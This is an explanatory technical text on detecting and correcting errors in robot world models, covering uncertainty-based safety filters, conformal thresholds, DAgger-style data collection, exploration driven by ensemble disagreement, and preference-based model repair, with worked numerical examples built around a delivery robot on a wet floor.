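For an agent with several sensors, the method looks for the subset of readings with the lowest KL surprise and discards the rest. Five sensors give 31 possible subsets. Instead of trying them all, the researchers used a faster search and found that it performed about as well. During training, they switched sensors off at random, because a missing sensor would otherwise cause surprise by itself.

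An agent with a single sensor can't switch to another, so it chooses between the observation and its own prediction. It first reconstructs the image without using its memory. If the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations from its normal average, the agent cleans up the image and checks it again. If the image fails again, the agent ignores it and continues from the model's predicted state. The prediction can drift meanwhile, so the agent resets its memory when it next accepts an image.

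In CARLA, a driving simulator, the researchers corrupted up to five sensors with noise, glare, blocked views and other faults, always leaving at least one sensor intact. The agent that selected its sensors kept earning high rewards as more sensors failed. The single-sensor version scored highest under all the kinds of corruption tested on a four-lane driving task.

They also applied the single-sensor method to the video model Cosmos, with 75% of the input frames corrupted. The average quality score of the generated videos rose about 7%, from 0.755 to 0.810. The gain was largest for jitter, from 0.719 to 0.812, and smallest for blocked views, from 0.787 to 0.810. The score combines measures of quality, consistency and smoothness, so it does not measure whether a robot would act better using the videos.

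This filter could do harm if the sensor is right and the model is wrong. Suppose a delivery robot with a camera and a gyroscope starts to spin on the wet patch. The gyroscope measures the rotation at once, while the camera image is still close to the prediction. The least surprising subset is then the camera alone, so the filter would discard the only reading that shows the spin.

### A threshold with a known false-alarm rate

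Some monitors try to warn before anything surprising happens. *MAIA* (2026) uses images, planned actions and force measurements to predict how an interaction will develop, and so anticipates abnormal contact. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) introduced UNISafe in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. It warns about unreliable predictions in general and also replaces the action.

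UNISafe adds an ensemble of latent predictors to a Dreamer model, as Berger and colleagues did, and measures the networks' disagreement about a step as

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

where H is a form of entropy with an exact formula for Gaussians and their mixtures. If five networks predict the same wide Gaussian, u is zero, because they agree that the outcome is noisy. If they predict five equally wide Gaussians that don't overlap, u is ln 5, or 1.61.

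UNISafe chooses the level of u that counts as too high by conformal prediction, which uses the same ranking formula as the error bound in *Dual-Frontier*. Suppose the engineers have 1,000 recorded drives that they did not use for training, each summarised by one uncertainty score, and they accept a false-alarm rate of 5%. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (1,000 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 950.95, rounded up to 951

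If the next drive is like the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is at or below the 951st smallest recorded score is therefore at least 951/1,001, or just over 95%. Using the 950th smallest would guarantee only 94.9%.

This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the 1,001 scores would not change their joint probability. Steps within a single drive are not exchangeable, because one slip makes the next few steps unusual too. Seo and colleagues therefore give each trajectory one score, usually the 95th percentile of the uncertainty across its steps. They used 500 calibration trajectories for a simulated car, 100 for a block-moving task and 30 for a real robot playing Jenga. A few steps in a normal trajectory can still exceed the threshold, because the score leaves out the highest 5%.

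If the environment changes after calibration, the new drive is no longer exchangeable with the old ones, and a threshold set at 5% may be exceeded on more or fewer than 5% of drives. If a cleaner waxes the corridor and uncertainty rises everywhere, 30% of drives might exceed the threshold, whether or not the wax is dangerous. A change can also lower the uncertainty scores. Tape over the camera, for example, could produce a plain grey image for which all five networks make similar predictions.

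The calculation also gives no limit on missed failures, because it uses only data from familiar conditions. *Foresight* (2026), a paper on a failure detector for robot arms, says that its guarantees require calibration data that match the conditions of use. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) found that a world model's uncertainty separated normal runs of a real two-armed robot from failed ones, although the method violated exchangeability, an assumption behind conformal prediction's guarantee. A threshold can work well without that guarantee, but engineers then have to measure its false-alarm rate.

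### Overriding an action before it happens

Stopping at the edge of the patch may be too late if the robot is moving fast. UNISafe therefore gives each state a safety margin and looks for the lowest margin that the agent will meet even if it acts as safely as possible:

margin = min{failure margin, κ(ε − u)}

V(z) = min{margin at z, highest V that any action can reach next}

The failure margin comes from a classifier trained on labelled failures, ε is the conformal threshold, and κ is a positive scaling factor. With ε = 0.5 and κ = 1, a wet step with u = 0.9 has a margin of −0.4. If the robot can no longer avoid that step, V is −0.4 or lower several steps before the robot reaches the water.

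The filter checks every action the robot's usual policy proposes. If u is at most ε and the next state's value V is above a small margin, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, it takes a fallback action from a policy trained to keep V high. In an extended version, the robot halts and asks for help if the fallback action is also too uncertain.

Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, a similar filter without the uncertainty term. In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each row covers 1,000 starting positions:

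| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The last version did not separate disagreement from noise. It failed slightly less often than standard UNISafe but left far more attempts unfinished.

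On the real Jenga robot, the researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe. Recorded actions do not change when a filter corrects them, so a policy that keeps attempting the same dangerous move could be harder to stop.

In the car simulation, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43% with a threshold 0.3 higher. A density estimate that used the predicted latent states without the actions recognised 56%. In one imagined trajectory, the car entered an unfamiliar danger zone and then jumped to a safe position. This jump matches the drift towards familiar states that Berger and colleagues found in Dreamer-style models. It is a reason to measure uncertainty about the transition as well as the state it produces.

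UNISafe assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no unknown disturbances or visual distractions. Seo and colleagues also point out that the world model can still mispredict a familiar transition.

### Why replanning leaves the model wrong

An agent that replans after every step also uses each observation, but only to update its estimate of the current state. Suppose the office gets a new carpet on which each command moves the robot 45 centimetres, while its model still predicts 50. Each new plan starts from the robot's true position, but the model's parameters have not changed, so the residual is 5 centimetres at every step and every 24-step plan overestimates the distance by 1.2 metres.

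Domberg and Schildbach's experiment with a real quadcopter showed a lasting error of this kind. Sensor readings updated the quadcopter's state throughout the flight, but the predictions of its vertical speed stayed wrong, probably because the real drone climbed more slowly than the simulated one. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes Feedback World Model, a method that updates the predictor's state with each observed next state. This gives the next prediction a better starting point, but correcting a wrong rule for how the wheels respond would require retraining.

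Replanning can even repeat a mistake. If the delivery robot spins and ends up at the dry edge of the patch, facing the door, its measured state is the same as before the attempt, so the planner will choose the crossing again. A latent model's memory could retain the spin, but this model's training data contained no spins, so it has not learned what a spin implies about the next attempt.

### Noise, sensor faults and changed dynamics

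A single residual can't show which response is right. Suppose the model predicts 50 centimetres and the position sensor reads 20. If a wheel slipped by chance, the robot should ignore the slip. If the sensor has failed, the robot should rely on its predictions or other sensors. If the floor has become slippery, the robot should stop trusting its predictions.

Checking whether errors persist helps to rule out noise. With CUSUM, an allowance of 2 centimetres and a threshold of 5, a lasting residual of 3 adds 1 to the sum at each step and triggers the alarm on the sixth. An isolated residual of 6 raises the sum to only 4, and the sum falls again when residuals return to normal. But a sensor with a constant bias triggers the alarm just as a slippery floor does. The alarm may also come too late, because the robot's crossing takes fewer than six steps. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues distinguish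 lasting changes from one-off errors in their definition of novelty, but their rule tests each observation separately, so one bad image can trigger it.

Comparing sensors can help identify a faulty one. When Domberg and Schildbach altered the arm's elbow, the largest discrepancy was in the elbow's rotational velocity, while nearby parts of the arm showed little or no change. On its own, a broken velocity sensor could equally have produced that pattern. But the fingertip readings and the ball's motion also departed from the predictions, which suggested a real change. Such comparisons are less useful when one cause affects several sensors, as glare can with two cameras.

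Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues treat persistent surprise as a sign of noise when the environment shows no corresponding structure. This was reasonable in their tests because they had corrupted the sensors themselves, but a deployed robot doesn't have that information. Labelled examples can help with failures that engineers already know about, and the survey describes an inspection system that separates successes, known failures and out-of-distribution cases. But such a system could classify both a new sensor fault and a newly slippery floor as out-of-distribution.

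The robot can sometimes learn more by acting. If it stops on level floor and its position sensor still reports movement, the sensor is probably faulty. If the reading is steady at rest but falls short again when the robot drives slowly over the same spot, the floor is the more likely cause. This second test requires driving onto the wet patch again.

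## Correcting the model with new data and feedback

Once the delivery robot has spun on the wet patch, it has a transition that its training data lacked. It can add such transitions to its data and refit the model, which can remove the error instead of only limiting the harm.

### Why acting repairs exploited errors

An agent that exploits its model goes to states whose value the model overestimates, so it collects data where the model most needs correcting. The delivery robot's model scores the straight route at 8.18 and the detour at 7.86, so the robot crosses the patch. Suppose it spins on three of its first ten crossings and then refits the model. The model now predicts a 30% chance of a spin, which lowers the straight route's score to 5.73, and the robot switches to the detour. Each earlier crossing lowered its expected return by 2.13 compared with the detour.

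The loop corrects optimistic errors much more reliably than pessimistic ones. Suppose the true chance of a spin is only 2%, so the straight route is worth 8.02 and is the better choice. The robot has an 18% chance of spinning at least once in ten crossings. If it spins once, the refitted model predicts a 10% chance of spinning, the straight route scores 7.36, and the robot takes the detour from then on. It collects no more data on the patch, so the error remains, like the undiscovered shortcut in Sutton's maze.

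### Training on the policy's own states

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the mathematical case for this loop by comparing it with a batch method, which collects all its data in advance, fits one model and uses the best policy in that model. For a policy π, let c(π) be the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often π visits the pair to how often the pair appears in the data. If the straight route spends 20% of its steps on wet floor and only 0.1% of the data come from there, c(π) for that route is at least 200. The engineers' data contain no wet floor, so with their data it is infinite.

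For any comparison policy π′, the batch method's policy π̂ satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ½ [c(π̂) + c(π′)] M ε

Here J is an expected total cost, so lower is better. ε is the model's average error on the data, and M is γ/(1 − γ)² times the range of possible costs. The formula assumes that the planner finds the best policy in the model. No method can avoid c(π′), because an agent can't expect to match a policy that spends its time where there are almost no data. The term c(π̂) is a problem because nobody knows π̂ in advance, and π̂ will tend to go to thinly covered regions where the model underestimates costs.

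Ross and Bagnell's remedy extends DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), an algorithm first developed for imitating experts. In each round, the agent takes half of its new transitions from an exploration source, such as an expert's drives, and half from running its current policy. It adds them to all the earlier data, refits the model and computes a new policy. For the best policy from any round, the guarantee becomes

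J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + c(π′) M ε̄

where ε̄ is the average error of each round's model on that round's new data. The term c(π̂) has gone. The loss depends on the model's errors along two paths, the one π̂ takes and the one π′ takes. The batch method has to infer both errors from data that may cover neither path. DAgger measures the first directly, because π̂ itself supplied half the data in its round.

The exploration half protects against the opposite mistake. If it includes some crossings of the wet patch, the robot keeps learning about the straight route even after its policy switches to the detour.

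Ross and Bagnell tested DAgger on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. The helicopter had to hover in noisy conditions and fly a "nose-in funnel", circling a point with its nose towards the centre. They tried three sources of exploration data: noisy samples around the desired flight path, an expert controller, and the same controller with added noise. DAgger learned good policies with all three. In each hovering test, the batch method did well with only one of them. An earlier algorithm that used the expert only in the first round improved at first and then stalled, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of further exploration data.

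In the hovering tests, DAgger eventually did better than the expert controller, which used a linear approximation of the true dynamics around the hover point. Noise kept pushing the helicopter away from that point, and DAgger fitted its linear model to the states the helicopter actually reached. Early failures were harmless because the tests were simulated, but a poor policy in the first round could destroy a real helicopter.

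### Exploring where the model is uncertain

An agent can also look for errors deliberately by giving itself a bonus for visiting states that should improve its model. The simplest bonus is the model's prediction error. *URLB* (2021), a benchmark of such methods, describes the main weakness of this bonus, known as the noisy TV problem. Random events always cause high prediction error, so the agent keeps returning to them even though it has nothing left to learn from them.

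Suppose a screen in the corridor shows black (0) or white (1) at random. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 however long the robot watches. If five models each estimate the average brightness from their own bootstrap sample of n frames, the variance between their estimates is about 0.25/n, which is 0.0025 after 100 frames and 0.000025 after 10,000. A bonus for disagreement therefore fades as the robot watches, unlike a bonus for prediction error. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) applied this idea to exploration in environments with random dynamics.

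Neural networks average less neatly than this. If the screen showed a different photograph each time, the networks' predictions might not agree until after a great many frames, so the robot could spend a long time watching.

Plan2Explore, which Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, introduced, seeks out disagreement that it expects to find in the future. It trains a Dreamer-style world model and, alongside it, five small networks that predict the features of the next image from the current latent state and action. The bonus is the variance of their predictions μₖ around their mean μ̄:

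bonus = (1/4) Σ ‖μₖ − μ̄‖²

A policy learns inside the world model to maximise this bonus over whole imagined rollouts. The agent then runs the policy in the environment, adds the results to its data, retrains everything and repeats.

Sekar and colleagues justify the bonus through information gain, the amount an observation is expected to reveal about the correct model. Like UNISafe's measure of disagreement, information gain is the entropy of the networks' combined prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. The average entropy represents noise. It is constant in Plan2Explore, which gives every network the same fixed variance, so the gain is largest where the networks' means are far apart. The entropy of the combined prediction has no simple formula, so Plan2Explore uses the variance of the means instead.

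Imagined rollouts let the agent aim for places it has not reached. Suppose the networks disagree only about the wet patch, ten steps from the mailroom. An agent that computes its bonus after the fact must first reach the patch by chance, and by the time it has learned to return, training on that visit may have shrunk the bonus. A Plan2Explore agent can find the disagreement in a rollout and drive straight to the patch. The agent did worse when Sekar and colleagues limited it to looking one step beyond its recorded states.

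"Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models" tested the Plan2Explore agent on 20 simulated control tasks with camera images as the only input, using three random seeds. The agent first explored without any reward. It then received a reward function, used it to label its stored data, and trained a policy in imagination without further interaction. Its performance came close to that of Dreamer, which had received rewards throughout, and exceeded it on a hopping task. In another test, a Dreamer agent that had collected data only while learning to run forward did about as badly as random exploration on running backward and on flipping forward and backward. Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks.

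Those simulated tasks contain little randomness, so the results do not show how well disagreement works when there is a noisy TV. The disagreement bonus also would not help a robot whose five networks all predict a clean crossing, because their agreement would give the robot no reason to visit the patch. Sutton's bonus for actions not tried recently would still send the robot there, because that bonus depends on time and not on the model.

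### Using disagreement to explore and to filter

An agent can use disagreement among networks both to seek out a state in the real world and to rely less on the same state in imagination. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) combines both uses in DreamerV3. The method calculates a score u for each imagined step from the disagreement among five small networks, then adds a weighted share of u to the predicted reward to encourage exploration.

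The filter works in two stages. First, it flags a step at depth t if

u > μₜ + 2σₜ

where μₜ and σₜ are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of u at that depth. It then discards the whole rollout if at least a quarter of the steps are flagged. With 16-step rollouts, four flagged steps on the wet patch would be enough, while three would not. The threshold varies with depth because disagreement rose along rollouts on all four benchmarks, and a variant with one threshold for all depths did worse. Berger and colleagues saw no such rise in their Dreamer-style agents, possibly because their networks predicted latent states instead of image features.

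The filter partly offsets the bonus by removing the rollouts with the highest disagreement, which would earn the largest bonuses, before the policy trains on them. This steers the agent towards moderately unfamiliar states. But because the thresholds are relative, the filter removes only rollouts that are unusual compared with the rest. Early in training, when most rollouts may be wrong, μₜ is also high, so many bad rollouts will pass.

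In the driving simulator CARLA, the agent earned a reward of 476 after 100,000 steps, compared with 375 for DreamerV3 and 413 for the best alternative. Exploration and filtering each improved on DreamerV3, and combining them worked best. The agent had a higher crash intensity than DreamerV3 (3,064 against 2,449), but it also drove further (502 metres against 391), so its crash intensity per metre was about the same.

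On six simulated control tasks, the average score rose from 456.5 to 607.9, and the method beat the competing methods on four of five Atari games. Liu and colleagues chose these tasks and games because DreamerV3 does poorly on them, so the gains are probably larger than they would be on a random selection. The tests measure reward, so they don't show whether the discarded rollouts were less accurate than those the agent kept.

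### Filling gaps in a video model's data

Hansen and Wang corrected their video world model in two ways. The first was to sample the existing training data evenly across tasks. Each of their 200 training tasks has 260 episodes, but episodes last from 25 to 1,000 steps, so sampling evenly across frames would draw the longest tasks 40 times as often as the shortest.

Further training with even sampling raised the quality of the model's rollouts by 0.88 decibels over the base model, though some of that gain could come from the extra training itself. Between versions with equal training that differed only in how they sampled data for the dynamics model, the gain from even sampling was 0.46 decibels.

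The second correction is to collect new data. The agent imagines candidate trajectories of 32 steps, scores them with one of the hallucination predictors described earlier, and executes the first 16 steps of the highest-scoring one. Hansen and Wang collected 50 trajectories this way for each of ten unseen and ten familiar tasks, then finetuned the model on them. For comparison, they also finetuned the model on equal amounts of data from other sources. The table gives results on the unseen tasks. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and rollout quality is measured against a baseline that repeats the last frame.

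| Finetuning data | Rollout quality (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| No actions taken | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Targeted at predicted hallucination | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Hansen and Wang point out that the model scored about 90% as high with targeted data as with expert or human data. But it already scored 0.276 without finetuning, so targeted data produced only 57% of the gain from expert or human data (0.049 of 0.086). The scores come from only three episodes per task, without error bars, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

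### Is coverage the main cause?

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is primarily a problem of data coverage. Their strongest evidence comes from the model's image encoder. On unseen tasks, the quality of its reconstructed images was poor, at 17 decibels, but rose to 38 after finetuning on the combined data. Encoders that other groups had trained on far larger datasets reached 32 to 37 decibels on the same tasks without finetuning.

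The planning scores fit the claim less well. Finetuning on random actions gave the model data on every unseen task and improved its rollouts by 15 decibels, yet the planning score fell from 0.276 to 0.228. Finetuning on data in which the agent took no actions lowered it to 0.163. Hansen and Wang argue that random actions do not guarantee broad coverage and that planning depends on a narrow set of states. This is plausible and matches the objective mismatch in other models, but it changes the claim from "more coverage reduces errors" to "coverage of the right states improves decisions". There may also be a simpler explanation. The planner starts its search from a policy that imitates recorded actions, so if finetuning updated that policy too, the data without actions would have taught it to do nothing.

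Direct measures of coverage also predicted failures less well than one would expect if poor coverage were the main cause. The number of training frames scored 0.53, barely above chance, at identifying tasks on which the model fails to beat the repeated frame. Distance to the nearest training data scored 0.73, and the model's own signals scored at least 0.92. These results do not refute the claim that poor coverage is the main cause, since frame counts are a crude measure and a thousand nearly identical frames cover very little.

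Hansen and Wang's results show that poor coverage causes a large share of their world model's errors, particularly in unfamiliar scenes. They do not show that coverage matters more than other possible causes, such as the model's size or design. Testing that would require comparing these causes, and Hansen and Wang trained their model at only one size.

### Correcting dynamics from preferences

Collecting new data requires access to the environment. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) proposed correcting the model with human judgements instead. A person compares two imagined segments and picks the more realistic one. Someone who can't demonstrate how to control a robot can still see that it should not pass through a wall.

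The judge has to be asked which segment is more realistic. If asked which one better achieves the task, the judge might pick a segment in which an imagined robot reaches the door by driving through a wall, and training would reinforce the error.

For a segment σ, the model's log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of its transitions:

ℓ(σ) = Σ log p̂(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The probability that the judge prefers segment A to segment B is then

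P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp[ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)])

Training raises this probability for the segments that the judge preferred. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance that the robot passes through a wall and a 10% chance that it stops. The formula gives a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or 14%, that the judge prefers stopping. If the judge prefers it, the loss is −ln(0.1/0.7), or about 1.95. If training swaps the model's two probabilities, the loss falls to 0.15.

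A single preference comparison carries little information. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models from scratch on small puzzles, they needed about a million preference labels to match or beat a model trained on 1,000 real transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a pretrained model and targets the comparisons it collects. It samples starting states with probability proportional to ensemble disagreement, generates candidate transitions from them, collects preferences between the candidates and finetunes the model. It then recalculates the disagreement for the next round.

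On 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2% when starting states were chosen by disagreement, and to 93.2% when they were chosen evenly. Choosing by disagreement helped less on 20-by-20 mazes, where it reached 94.9% against 93.2%. On two continuous control tasks, choosing states evenly worked better in the setting with two candidates per question, which suggests that disagreement was a poorer guide there.

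In these experiments, a program rather than a person chose the preferred segment by measuring distance from the true next state, so the labels were free of the mistakes a person would make. Bhamidipaty and colleagues showed that prediction errors and disagreement fell in the repaired models, which should make exploitation harder, but they did not train a policy in those models or measure exploitation.

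Preferences would also be of limited use on the wet patch. A clean crossing and a spin are both realistic, and a comparison can't show that the first happens 70% of the time and the second 30%. If the judge always chose the more common outcome, training would push the model towards predicting a clean crossing every time.

### Adapting to changed dynamics

Even a correct model becomes wrong if the environment changes, as with the new carpet that shortens each of the robot's steps from 50 to 45 centimetres. Full retraining may take too long. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model so that a small update from recent experience would be enough. In one version, the model takes a gradient step on its error over the last M steps:

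θ′ = θ − α ∇ error(last M steps; θ)

Training then chooses the starting parameters θ so that the updated parameters θ′ predict the next K steps well. This favors models that are easy to correct over models that are right on average across all conditions.

Suppose θ is the predicted distance per command, the error is half the squared residual, and α is 0.8. One update on the new carpet lowers the prediction from 50 centimetres to 50 − 0.8 × 5 = 46 centimetres. Over a 24-step plan, the overestimate falls from 1.2 metres to 24 centimetres.

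Nagabandi and colleagues combined this with model-predictive control, which let a small legged robot adapt to a lost leg, new terrain and a towed load. The method needs training data from varied conditions and a few steps of experience after each change. A robot that spends only four steps on wet floor may leave the patch or spin before its model adapts. Feedback World Model, the newer method from the previous section, corrects only the predictor's state, so it is less suited to a lasting change such as the carpet.

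### Stale data and forgetting

Slower retraining raises the question of what to do with old data. If the robot has 10,000 transitions from the old floor and 100 from the carpet, a model that can't tell them apart will predict the average, 49.95 centimetres. It would need 40,000 carpet transitions to lower the prediction to 46 centimetres.

Deleting old data has the opposite risk. Suppose the robot keeps only its latest 1,000 transitions. After about 42 deliveries by the detour, it has deleted every record of a spin, and the refitted model may again predict that the robot can cross the patch without spinning. The robot would then return to the patch and have to relearn that it can spin there.

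A model can also forget when its stored data are unchanged, because finetuning on new examples changes parameters that older predictions depend on. In the puzzle game Sokoban, finetuning on preferences from evenly chosen states raised the pretrained model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that choosing states evenly uses many updates on transitions the model already predicts well, and can replace those correct predictions with flawed imagined transitions.

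Mixing familiar and new tasks during finetuning reduces the risk of forgetting. Hansen and Wang included ten familiar tasks alongside the ten new ones, and planning scores on the familiar tasks rose with every source of data. They do not report planning scores for the other 190 training tasks, where forgetting would be more likely.

### When correction fails

An offline agent has a fixed dataset, so it can't collect the transitions it lacks. It can sample its data more evenly, but if every transition was recorded on a dry floor, no weighting will let the model learn the dynamics of a wet one. Preferences from a judge can add some information from outside the dataset, provided the judge can recognise the model's error.

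Other states are too dangerous to visit. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a robotaxi that kept driving with a pedestrian trapped underneath. Its model did not represent this situation, and nobody could reproduce it to collect data. Engineers can sometimes reduce the danger, for example by sending the delivery robot across the patch slowly and without a parcel. But its wheels may slip only at full speed, so the most important data, on how the robot slips, would still be missing.

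The third obstacle is a model that can't represent the true dynamics. Ross and Bagnell show, without assuming that the model can be perfect, that DAgger either finds a good policy or reveals that no available model fits the combined data well. In the second case, engineers need a different kind of model.

World models may also need different inputs. Suppose the pipe leaks on half of all days, and the robot spins on 30% of crossings when the floor is wet. Without a moisture sensor, its model can at best predict a 15% chance of a spin on every crossing, wet or dry. The straight route then scores 6.95, so the robot always takes the detour and loses 0.32 on each delivery when the floor is dry. More crossings would make the 15% estimate more precise, but only a sensor or a memory of that day's earlier crossings would let the robot judge whether the floor is wet.
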